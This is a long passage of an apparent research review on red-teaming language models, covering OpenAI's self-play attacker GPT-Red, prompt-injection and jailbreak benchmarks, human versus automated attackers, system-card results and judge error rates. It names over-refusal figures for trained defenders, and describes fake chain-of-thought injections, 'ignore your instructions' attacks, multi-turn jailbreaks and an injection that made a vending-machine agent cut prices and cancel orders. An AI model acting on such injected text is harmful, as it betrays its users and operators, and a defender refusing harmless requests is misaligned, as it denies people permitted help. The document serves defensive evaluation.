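### Frozen attackers, trained attackers and several defenders

OpenAI tested self-play in smaller experiments on direct injections. It trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model with frozen weights, the same kind of model but able to practise on the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to attacks not used in training. This is OpenAI's most direct evidence that training the attacker helps the defender, although it covers only one type of attack and a small model.

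During these runs, the attacker's success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell once the defender had learned to resist it. Early attacks told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones included what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the planted text imitates the defender's written reasoning. The defender then treats the planted conclusion as its own and acts on it.

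Training only the attacker, against a fixed defender, gave worse results. The attacker learned to beat that defender but did poorly against others, and it was more prone to mode collapse. Self-play with a single defender also often led to mode collapse. An invented example with three attacks and three defenders shows why adding defenders can help.

| Attack | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
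|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 60% |

If the attacker meets only defender 1, it does best by always using attack A, and it will gradually stop using B and C. If it meets all three defenders equally often, always using A succeeds only 27% of the time. An attacker that first identifies which defender it faces can reach 60%, so keeping all three attacks is useful. Using several defenders helps only if they have different weaknesses, so three copies of defender 1 would be no better than one.

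OpenAI checked this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. It then tried the attacks found on each defender against the other eight, and many failed to transfer, evidently because the attacker had tailored them to each model. But OpenAI doesn't report how varied the attacks were with one defender compared with nine, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a range of earlier models, including GPT-5.5. It then used the finished attacker to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

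### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 range from almost perfect resistance to roughly even odds.

| Test | Where the attacks came from | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in new settings | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Replayed human injections | People, in a 2025 competition | None succeeded |
| Injection exercise in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, practising on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded |
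| Stored fake chain-of-thought attacks | A specialised attacker | 4.1% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, new data sets and a new type of task | Attacks that had worked before | The model resisted 50% to 89% |

The 0.05% figure, from OpenAI's announcement, is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the weak ones. It also covers only direct injections, where the defender has to prioritize one set of instructions over another. In the injection exercise, the attack is hidden in material that the model needs for its task, and GPT-Red can practise on GPT-5.6 before it submits anything.

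The test in the last row is harder because OpenAI chose stronger attacks for it. OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole data sets and every agentic coding task, in which the model edits files and runs commands, out of training. Some of the remaining failures may not be real, since OpenAI says wrong labels and ambiguous cases make a perfect score impossible on some of its tests.

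The figure of under 4% is also an average per attempt, and a persistent attacker would be more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 56% of the time, though every attempt may fail in some scenarios. OpenAI also ran the exercise without the additional safeguards that protect its products.

None of these tests uses a strong attacker that GPT-5.6 has not trained with. GPT-Red generated both the weak attacks used in training and the strong attacks used in the test, so the test shows that GPT-5.6 can resist stronger attacks from an attacker it trained with. People wrote the human attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it. The attacker in the injection exercise can adapt, but it is again GPT-Red.

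The results from SEAS suggest that OpenAI could run a better test by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and then measuring its success again. The final SEAS target resisted the original attacker 97% of the time, but the newest attacker succeeded against it 74% of the time. GPT-Red has trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help it train a stronger attacker.

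It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red. In OpenAI's main comparison on direct injections, resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Still, GPT-Red's own training had uncovered this type of attack, and such a large gain against it is hard to explain unless training on GPT-Red's attacks helped.

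### Attacks that received less training

OpenAI says that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and jailbreaks, and that GPT-5.6 has improved less in these areas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the versions released in August, found that they resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as recent earlier models. Those tests used the models' lowest reasoning setting, whereas the injection tests used a high one, so the results are not strictly comparable.

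Even after training on GPT-Red's injections, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused only 59% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, according to OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5%. IBM's LLMON models similarly resisted planted instructions far better than attacks from hostile users.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's improvement to new training techniques and says the improvement extends to longer conversations. It doesn't describe the techniques, so the improvement can't be counted as evidence for self-play.

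None of these experiments trained a model on attacks in one language and tested it in another, or trained it on text and tested it on images. OpenAI's direct injections include several languages and its planted injections include pictures, but it reports no separate results for either. OpenAI came closest to testing transfer when it trained GPT-5.6 on injections in web pages, emails and other tools, then tested it on held-out coding tasks.

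OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests that combine an image with a harmful request. GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies at least 97.5% of the time in all four categories. Earlier models scored about the same, so these tests could hardly have detected an improvement. A proper test would be to train one copy of a model on English text attacks and another on attacks in many languages and formats, then attack both copies in Zulu, with images and in speech.

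### Over-refusal, lost ability and compute

In the Self-RedTeam experiments, the version with the lowest attack success rate also refused many harmless prompts. It was trained without private reasoning, and attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against it 6.2% of the time, but it answered only 47% of the harmless prompts. The version trained with private reasoning and conversation data answered 80.6%, and the starting model answered 99.2%.

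The measured rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on which harmless prompts the researchers use. Morasso and colleagues tested their trained models on 400 everyday instructions, and their reported precision implies that the models wrongly rejected about 12 to 26 of them, or 3% to 6%. This is an easy test because everyday instructions look nothing like attacks. For SEAS, Diao and colleagues had experts write 300 harmless prompts in the style of attacks, and the target model wrongly refused fewer of them over the three rounds. SEAS therefore offers some evidence that a model can become safer without becoming more cautious, at least when it starts with no safety training.

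Training can also damage other abilities. In Self-RedTeam, the score for following instructions fell from 73.8% to 40.9% with self-play alone, and replies in a test of open-ended conversation shrank to about a quarter of their former average length. Adding ordinary conversation to the training raised the score to 59.2%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed in any version. Samvelyan and colleagues' fine-tuned model lost less than a point on MMLU and on school mathematics, and a reward model's rating of its helpfulness fell only slightly. They did not test how well it followed detailed instructions, the ability that suffered most in Self-RedTeam.

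OpenAI says that its training left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected and that it tested for over-refusal, but it has not published scores from those tests. In the prompt-injection exercises, the reward for finishing the user's task should discourage needless refusals. In the jailbreak exercises, the defender's reward depends only on avoiding harm, so the rest of its training has to keep it helpful.

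The amount of computing used varies enormously. Morasso and colleagues trained two of their three models in 2 hours and 40 minutes each on a single data-centre chip, not counting the search for attacks. GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 chip-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, on a separate automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests to GPT-5.6.

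Self-play also produces a capable attacker, which developers have to keep secure. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for the attacker and the defender, so anyone who downloads the defender also gets the attacker. Liu and colleagues consider the risk small, partly because the shared model sometimes refused to write attacks. Training two separate models would reduce the risk further but would require more computing power.

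## Comparisons between human and automated attackers

In 2024 and 2025, human attackers clearly outperformed automated ones in tests where both had the same task. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had far outperformed people. Humans and automated attackers have never worked under equal conditions, so some of the reversal may come from how the researchers set up the tests.

### Scale AI's test of 2024

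*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) compared human testers with six automated methods on 240 HarmBench behaviours. The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different published defence. The human testers, most of whom had already red-teamed at least three leading models, worked through a chat window and could not see the models' internals.

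A human tester had 30 minutes for each behaviour. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second tester started again without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected one, a third tester tried and another reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then screened the replies for harm, which removed between 6% and 12% of the successes the reviewers had accepted. An automated attack counted as successful if GPT-4o and one human reviewer both judged it so.

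| Defence | Human testers | Best automated method | Any of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, so they are not strictly comparable with the human figure. On the other three defences, human attackers beat all six automated methods combined by 20 to 65 points.

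The automated methods, which included PAIR and GCG, put each attack into one message. The testers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the automated method closest to what the testers did, because its code was not yet available. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the attackers' skill and how much from the advantage of a conversation. Ha and colleagues later rewrote the testers' 537 successful conversations as single prompts, which worked about as often as the originals. That suggests the testers' wording mattered more than spreading the attack over several turns, although Ha and colleagues used other target models.

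People had further advantages. Up to three of them could work on a behaviour, with no limit on queries, and they could apply what they learned from one behaviour to the next. In a survey after the project, some testers described learning which words set off a defence and avoiding them, whereas a program like PAIR starts each behaviour from scratch. One tester had another language model write fake scholarly articles to show the target, so some of the material in the human attacks was machine-written. The programs had advantages too. Two of them could use the model's internals, and they cost far less than the human testers. Li and colleagues warn that a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

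The study gives better evidence that automated results are a poor guide to human ones. RR and LAT were almost equally robust against the six automated methods combined, at 8.3% and 10.0%, but were 24 points apart against human attackers.

### Adaptive programs and a crowd of contestants

The automated methods in Scale AI's test ran with default settings, and programs tuned to each defence might have done better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested such programs on 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned programs succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

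More than 500 people also took part in a contest to break the defences. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counts as broken if any one person breaks it, so the result doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the program. The collective rate is still the right measure for a defence that many people will attack, since one successful attack is enough.

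Nasr and colleagues contrast this with research on image classifiers, where simple algorithms break defences far more reliably than any person can. In 2025 they knew of no equally reliable algorithm for language models, and they recommended that companies keep using human testers and tell the testers how the defences work.

### GPT-Red against the contestants

OpenAI's comparison uses scenarios from a different contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user.

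OpenAI built its own copy of the contest and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

Both the contestants and GPT-Red could test attacks before submitting them. The contestants saw the agent's reply to each attempt, but GPT-Red could get more information, including feedback from judge models. It had also trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, while the contestants didn't know which model they were attacking because the organisers had hidden the names.

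OpenAI also did not match the human attackers and GPT-Red on hours, cost or number of attempts. The organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the second wave of the contest, and it received fewer attempts than any other model. People could switch to an easier model or scenario whenever they liked, but GPT-Red had to attack GPT-5.1.

The 13% is also hard to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues' test set contains at most nine successful attacks for each model and scenario pair. It includes 109 that worked on GPT-5.1, so people must have broken at least 13 scenarios on that model. That would be 35% of the 37 scenarios in the two main waves, and more if GPT-5.1 faced only some of them. The 13% can't be the share of all attempts that succeeded either, because no model's rate exceeded 8.5%.

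OpenAI's technical paper calls the measure an average success rate. The human figure may be an average over individual attacks, or it may cover only some of the scenarios. If it is an average over attacks, it includes people's weaker attempts, while GPT-Red's figure covers attacks that GPT-Red had already tested and revised.

The scoring rules could matter as much. Against GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter to half of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also met the conditions on the final reply. If OpenAI's copy scored only the action, GPT-Red had a much easier task than the contestants.

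OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, help explain the gap. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human figure when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target, and did much better when it had access to the target. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. Practice on the target and training as an attacker therefore both help. This comparison between programs is also cleaner than the one with people.

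GPT-Red would probably still beat the average contestant under equal conditions, but how it would do against the best ones is unknown. An average success rate does not show how well the strongest contestants did. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the contest's activity. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. Four people each wrote one whole family, and the largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

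### Finding more failures or finding new kinds

OpenAI says its result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The contest couldn't test this because its organisers had already chosen the harmful action, where the injection would go and the rule for success. It could only measure who reached those goals more often.

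Testers find some failures only when they work without a fixed goal. Red-teamers trying GPT-4o's speech feature, for instance, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A program can search for that failure once someone has described it, but a list of harmful requests would probably not have included it.

Programs can discover new techniques for a given goal. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red independently found fake chain-of-thought attacks. Contestants used the same idea in late 2025, and it is unclear whether they or GPT-Red found it first. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

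A fairer test of discovery would give people and programs the same agent, the same budget and no list of goals. Reviewers who didn't know whether a person or a program had found each failure could then decide which failures were new.

### The capability gap

Human testers may find even set tasks harder as models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by pairing attackers and targets of different abilities. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that the models would agree to attack, then ran more than 600 pairings on 50 HarmBench behaviours. Each attacker used up to four methods, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, and the researchers kept the best result for each pair.

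They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive when the attacker is more capable. For the typical target, the predicted attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta-0.79)}}$$

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A curve fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family also predicted results on leading closed models fairly well.

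The researchers then used the typical curve to forecast how well a human attacker would do, assuming a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the results of applying their formula to four possible targets.

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success for a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

No people took part in the experiment, so the forecast treats a person as a language model with a certain test score. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything a human tester might try, and that people carry discoveries from one task to another. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering, so a person could be much better at persuasion than an overall score suggests.

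General ability can also be a poor measure of attacking skill because training can improve attacking skill without improving general ability. For example, training alone more than doubled the success rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker. Panfilov and colleagues anticipated this problem but noted that specially trained attackers often did poorly against newer targets.

Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training. The injection contest, in which people attacked 13 models, provides a rough check. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31, not statistically significant) between a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and how often attacks on it succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and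 4.8% on Kimi K2. A model's resistance seems to depend more on how its developer trains it than on how capable it is, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability, and the contest tested injections rather than jailbreaks.

Both explanations suggest that testing by hand will get harder, since developers are improving capability and safety training together. But this forecast depends on attackers' ability staying fixed. A tester who uses a strong language model to write and revise attacks, as the tester with the fake articles did in a small way, gets better tools with each new release.

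### How developers combine people and programs

OpenAI uses manual, automated and mixed red-teaming, and brings in outside experts for both manual and automated testing. It plans to keep using people and outside organisations alongside GPT-Red.

People can also direct GPT-Red, which OpenAI says responds well to a few examples or general guidance on strategy. A tester who notices a new weakness can therefore describe it once and have GPT-Red look for it in many settings, which would take far longer by hand.

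Human attacks are also useful after a contest ends. Gray Swan, which ran the injection contest, gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Attacks that had broken the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, transferred especially well. The 44 in the test set worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Developers can easily replay such attacks against every new version, although a replay can't adapt to the new model.

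People also need to check the programs' results. When OpenAI replayed the contest's attacks against GPT-5.6, the automated scoring recorded one success, which a human reviewer found was a grading error.

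## Reports from developers and deployed systems

Academic researchers mostly attack models without the safeguards used in products, and these models are often small or old. Developers can test their newest models with or without those safeguards, but they also decide which results to publish. Most of the published results appear in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

### What the system cards cover

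OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two automated jailbreak tests. The first uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. In the second test, attackers hold a conversation with Astra and adapt to its answers. An attacker gets *n* attempts, and Astra passes only if it resists all of them. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on.

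Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.6, whose injection tests included no strong attacker that the model hadn't trained with. But OpenAI built all the attackers, and these may miss the same weaknesses.

OpenAI used GPT-Red again to test injections planted in outside material. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI also reports results from Gray Swan on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public contests. Gray Swan estimates that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

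The same model therefore has a failure rate of 0.21% on one injection test and 8.5% on the other. Extra attempts don't fully explain the gap, since at a rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan also selected its attacks, while GPT-Red's average includes weak ones, and Astra had trained against an automated attacker similar to GPT-Red. Compared with the previous model, failures fell by a factor of 18 on GPT-Red's attacks but only by a factor of 3 on the contest attacks. Overfitting to GPT-Red would produce this pattern, but so could a few very vulnerable scenarios that kept the contest figure high even if most had improved.

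Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, and in September it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on a similar external benchmark. The June system card also covers adaptive attackers. According to a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026), these attackers succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

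The 0.41% is probably a share of attempts, because a share of scenarios that small would require more than 240 scenarios. If so, and if attempts were independent, an attacker who used all 200 attempts would break 56% of scenarios. The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios.

Google's published results are harder to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports some internal safety results as changes from an earlier model, and states that they come from automated evaluations, not red-teaming. Google says elsewhere that constant automated attacks on Gemini have significantly increased its protection against planted injections, but gives no rate. The table therefore uses the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash that AutoPI cites.

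| Model | Injection attacks | What the rate counts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Average over queries | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Stored attacks from contests | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adaptive attacker | Probably single attempts, 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker free to choose its technique | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | 40% |

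These figures can't be used to rank the three companies, because Astra's 0.21% and Fable's 0.41% come from different attackers and different tasks, and Google's attacker had ten times as many attempts as Gray Swan allowed.

OpenAI also doesn't name the languages used in the robustness section of the Astra card, so readers can't tell whether Astra would resist the same attackers in Zulu. For harmful requests that combine text and images, OpenAI reused a test it had introduced with an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent.

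Results for a flagship model may not apply to the cheaper models released alongside it. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's October card, gives an indirect-injection score of 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. If this score and Astra's come from the same test, Luna fails 20 times as often as Astra.

### Testing with the safeguards on or off

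OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that screen requests and replies in its products. Such tests measure how well the model itself refuses, while tests of the whole product come closer to what an attacker would face. The difference is especially important for Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

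When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system may pass the request to an older model. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of version 5.1 ran on this fallback model. Testing the main model alone could not have found those failures. The safeguards also interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks, which is why Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

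Safeguards can hide a fault in the model underneath, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with the classifiers off, rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading biological screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, the weakness would have remained, and the classifiers would have been the only protection against those requests.

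Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also saw jailbreak resistance get worse, and then adjusted the boundaries for refusing high-risk requests. Robustness can therefore fall from one version to the next, even at a company that trains heavily for it.

### Outside tests of several models

Outside testers can give every model the same attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for 54 models, using jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The company keeps the test prompts private so that developers can't train on them. Single attempts at chemical requests succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These two figures are comparable, unlike those in the system cards. But Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests, and a single-attempt rate doesn't measure how well a model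 would resist a program that keeps trying.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises, which obscure every request in the same way, rarely worked, and most of the successful attacks were ones that adapted to the model's replies. A developer who tested these models only with fixed disguises would therefore have found few failures.

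### GPT-Red and the vending machine

In 2026, OpenAI tried GPT-Red on another company's deployed system, a vending machine that Andon Labs had put in OpenAI's office. An AI agent set the machine's prices, ordered stock and handled customers' orders. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and access to a simulated copy. GPT-Red could send attacks to the simulated agent, watch which tools it called, and revise the attacks.

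It then used the result on the real machine and met all three of its objectives. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed. It ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and it cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws to those responsible, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the result in July.

The case proves that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent and cause real losses. Whether it succeeded is also easier to judge than with most jailbreaks, because nobody has to decide if a price change was harmful enough to count. GPT-Red did not have every detail of the agent's model and software, and most outside attackers would not either.

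GPT-Red practiced on a simulation that closely matched the real system, which an outside attacker might not have had. The simulation let GPT-Red fail without alerting anyone, and its similarity to the real agent probably made the attack more likely to transfer. OpenAI's announcement leaves out the number of practice attacks and whether a person or an untrained model could have done the same. One success on one machine also doesn't show how often GPT-Red would succeed against other agents. OpenAI chose which case to describe, and readers don't know whether it tried others that failed.

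In a second test from the announcement, GPT-Red attacked a live coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios it had not trained on, trying to make the agent send out private data. It succeeded in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did when prompted to attack, and used fewer tokens. This is some evidence that GPT-Red's training helped, beyond the underlying model's ability, though the test was narrow, with only ten scenarios and one small target model.

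### Routine testing with garak and PyRIT

Few organisations can train their own GPT-Red. Many use free tools instead, such as garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia. A user connects it to a model and chooses a set of probes, each of which sends prompts aimed at one kind of weakness. Detectors check the replies, and the program reports how often each probe succeeded. Many probes use stored prompts or fixed rewrites, such as encoded text, so a team can run the same scan on every new version of its model and compare the results. At least one probe uses an attacker model that responds to the target. A scan that finds no weaknesses is modest evidence of safety, because recent Claude models already resist the kind of attack the stored probes use.

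Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) lets users build their own tests from seed prompts, programs that rewrite them, attack strategies and judges. It can run multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo. When Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, it said that its red team had used the tool to produce several thousand malicious prompts for one type of harm and score a Copilot assistant's replies in hours rather than weeks.

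PyRIT is less suited to agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it doesn't natively model an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. A tester can describe a permission in a prompt, but PyRIT won't enforce it. To test whether an agent would really cancel a customer's order, a team would have to connect PyRIT to a working copy of the agent and check the order afterward, much as OpenAI did with the vending machine.

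After an outside red-teaming campaign, OpenAI turns suitable examples found by human testers into automated tests that it can repeat on later models. For Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Such tests are good for detecting old faults that return, but they can't be used to search for faults that nobody has reported.

In July 2026, Siva Kumar described Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a programme meant to widen that search by working with universities and regional experts. Regional experts could be particularly useful for writing seeds about local harms, such as the toxic products in the Hausa study, and PyRIT could then vary those seeds thousands of times. Whether EXTRA improves testing will depend on how many of its findings Microsoft's existing tools would have missed.

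### Scale AI's test of cyber misuse

Scale AI compared models on 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts. People wrote all the prompts, according to Oathout and colleagues, and a model only judged the replies, so the test doesn't measure how well generated attacks work.

Scale AI ran the test on six models in September 2026 and published the results in November. The prompts covered eight kinds of capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A reply counted as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The company sells this kind of testing, which gives it an interest in finding that models need more of it.

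Its wider scoring method measures how serious each failure is, which a single success rate does not show. Graders first rate the request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. For example, providing a working security scanner is a medium-severity failure if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user had named a target.

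### Whether generated attacks resemble real misuse

The paper *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen et al., 2024) presents the best-known collection of users' attacks, 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. One highly effective prompt had stayed online for more than 240 days. Such prompts spread because once someone has written an elaborate role play, other people can reuse it by inserting their own requests. An automated attacker usually writes a new attack for each request instead.

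Generated and human-written attacks overlap in their tactics, partly because developers build automated attackers from human examples. WildTeaming, whose tactics Zymet and colleagues recombined, took many of them from records of real conversations with chatbots. But resistance to generated attacks doesn't fully carry over to human-written ones. The Self-RedTeam defender trained with self-play and ordinary conversation resisted WildJailbreak's generated attacks better than the DAN attacks, which come from jailbreaks that users wrote. Some gap was likely, because the training seeds came from WildJailbreak. It would be worth knowing whether training on users' jailbreaks similarly leaves a defender less resistant to generated attacks.

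Serious misuse may look like neither kind of jailbreak. Oathout and colleagues recount a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. They also warn that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, or pretend to be security testers. A benchmark that sends one openly harmful request and scores one reply would miss much of this. Multi-turn attackers come closer, but most still try to get a single harmful answer rather than sustained help with a long project.

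OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations based on real use. It chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. The Astra card reports these results separately from the jailbreak results and doesn't compare users' attacks with those written by GPT-Red. A developer could make that comparison by sorting both sets of attacks by tactic and purpose, without publishing the prompts.

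Even then, the developer could include only the misuse it had noticed. A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it quiet, unlike someone who posts one online for others to see. Detection can bias the sample further. If a company trains its monitoring software on generated attacks, the software will be best at spotting real attacks that resemble them, so the real attacks on record will look more like generated ones than real attacks overall do.

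Developers can estimate how many successful attacks their monitors miss by planting known attacks in live traffic and counting how many are caught. If the monitors catch 60 of 100 planted attacks and flag 30 real successes, the true number of real successes would be about 50, provided that real attacks are as easy to detect as planted ones. If real attackers hide their attacks better, the true number would be higher.

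Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests from its system cards because recent models do almost perfectly on them. That keeps the cards focused on harder tests, but outsiders would have no published score showing if a later model did worse on the old ones.

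## Checks on judges, budgets and success rates

An attack success rate is based on a judge's verdicts, so it includes the judge's mistakes. Researchers check a judge by having people label a sample of replies and comparing their labels with the judge's. Recall is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful.

Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 replies from a target model, of which 20 are harmful. The judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones.

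| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The judge labels 67 replies as successes, but only 18 are real, a precision of 27%. The measured success rate is therefore 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. Accuracy is a poor guide when harmful replies are rare, because this judge is right about 94.9% of the replies, while one that labelled every reply harmless would be right about 98%.

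*JailMeter* (2026) found a milder version of this when it tested judges on 330 replies that weren't refusals. HarmBench's judge was right 79.7% of the time, but only 52.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. These figures imply that it counted about 112 successes, while people counted 73.

If the judge's error rates are known, they can be used to correct the result. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate *m* in terms of the true rate α, the recall *t* and the false-positive rate *f*, which is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags:

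$$m = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. But if *f* were 6%, the same measurement would give a true rate of 0.8%. A check on 300 harmless replies would leave *f* uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, which is too imprecise to correct a rate this low.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

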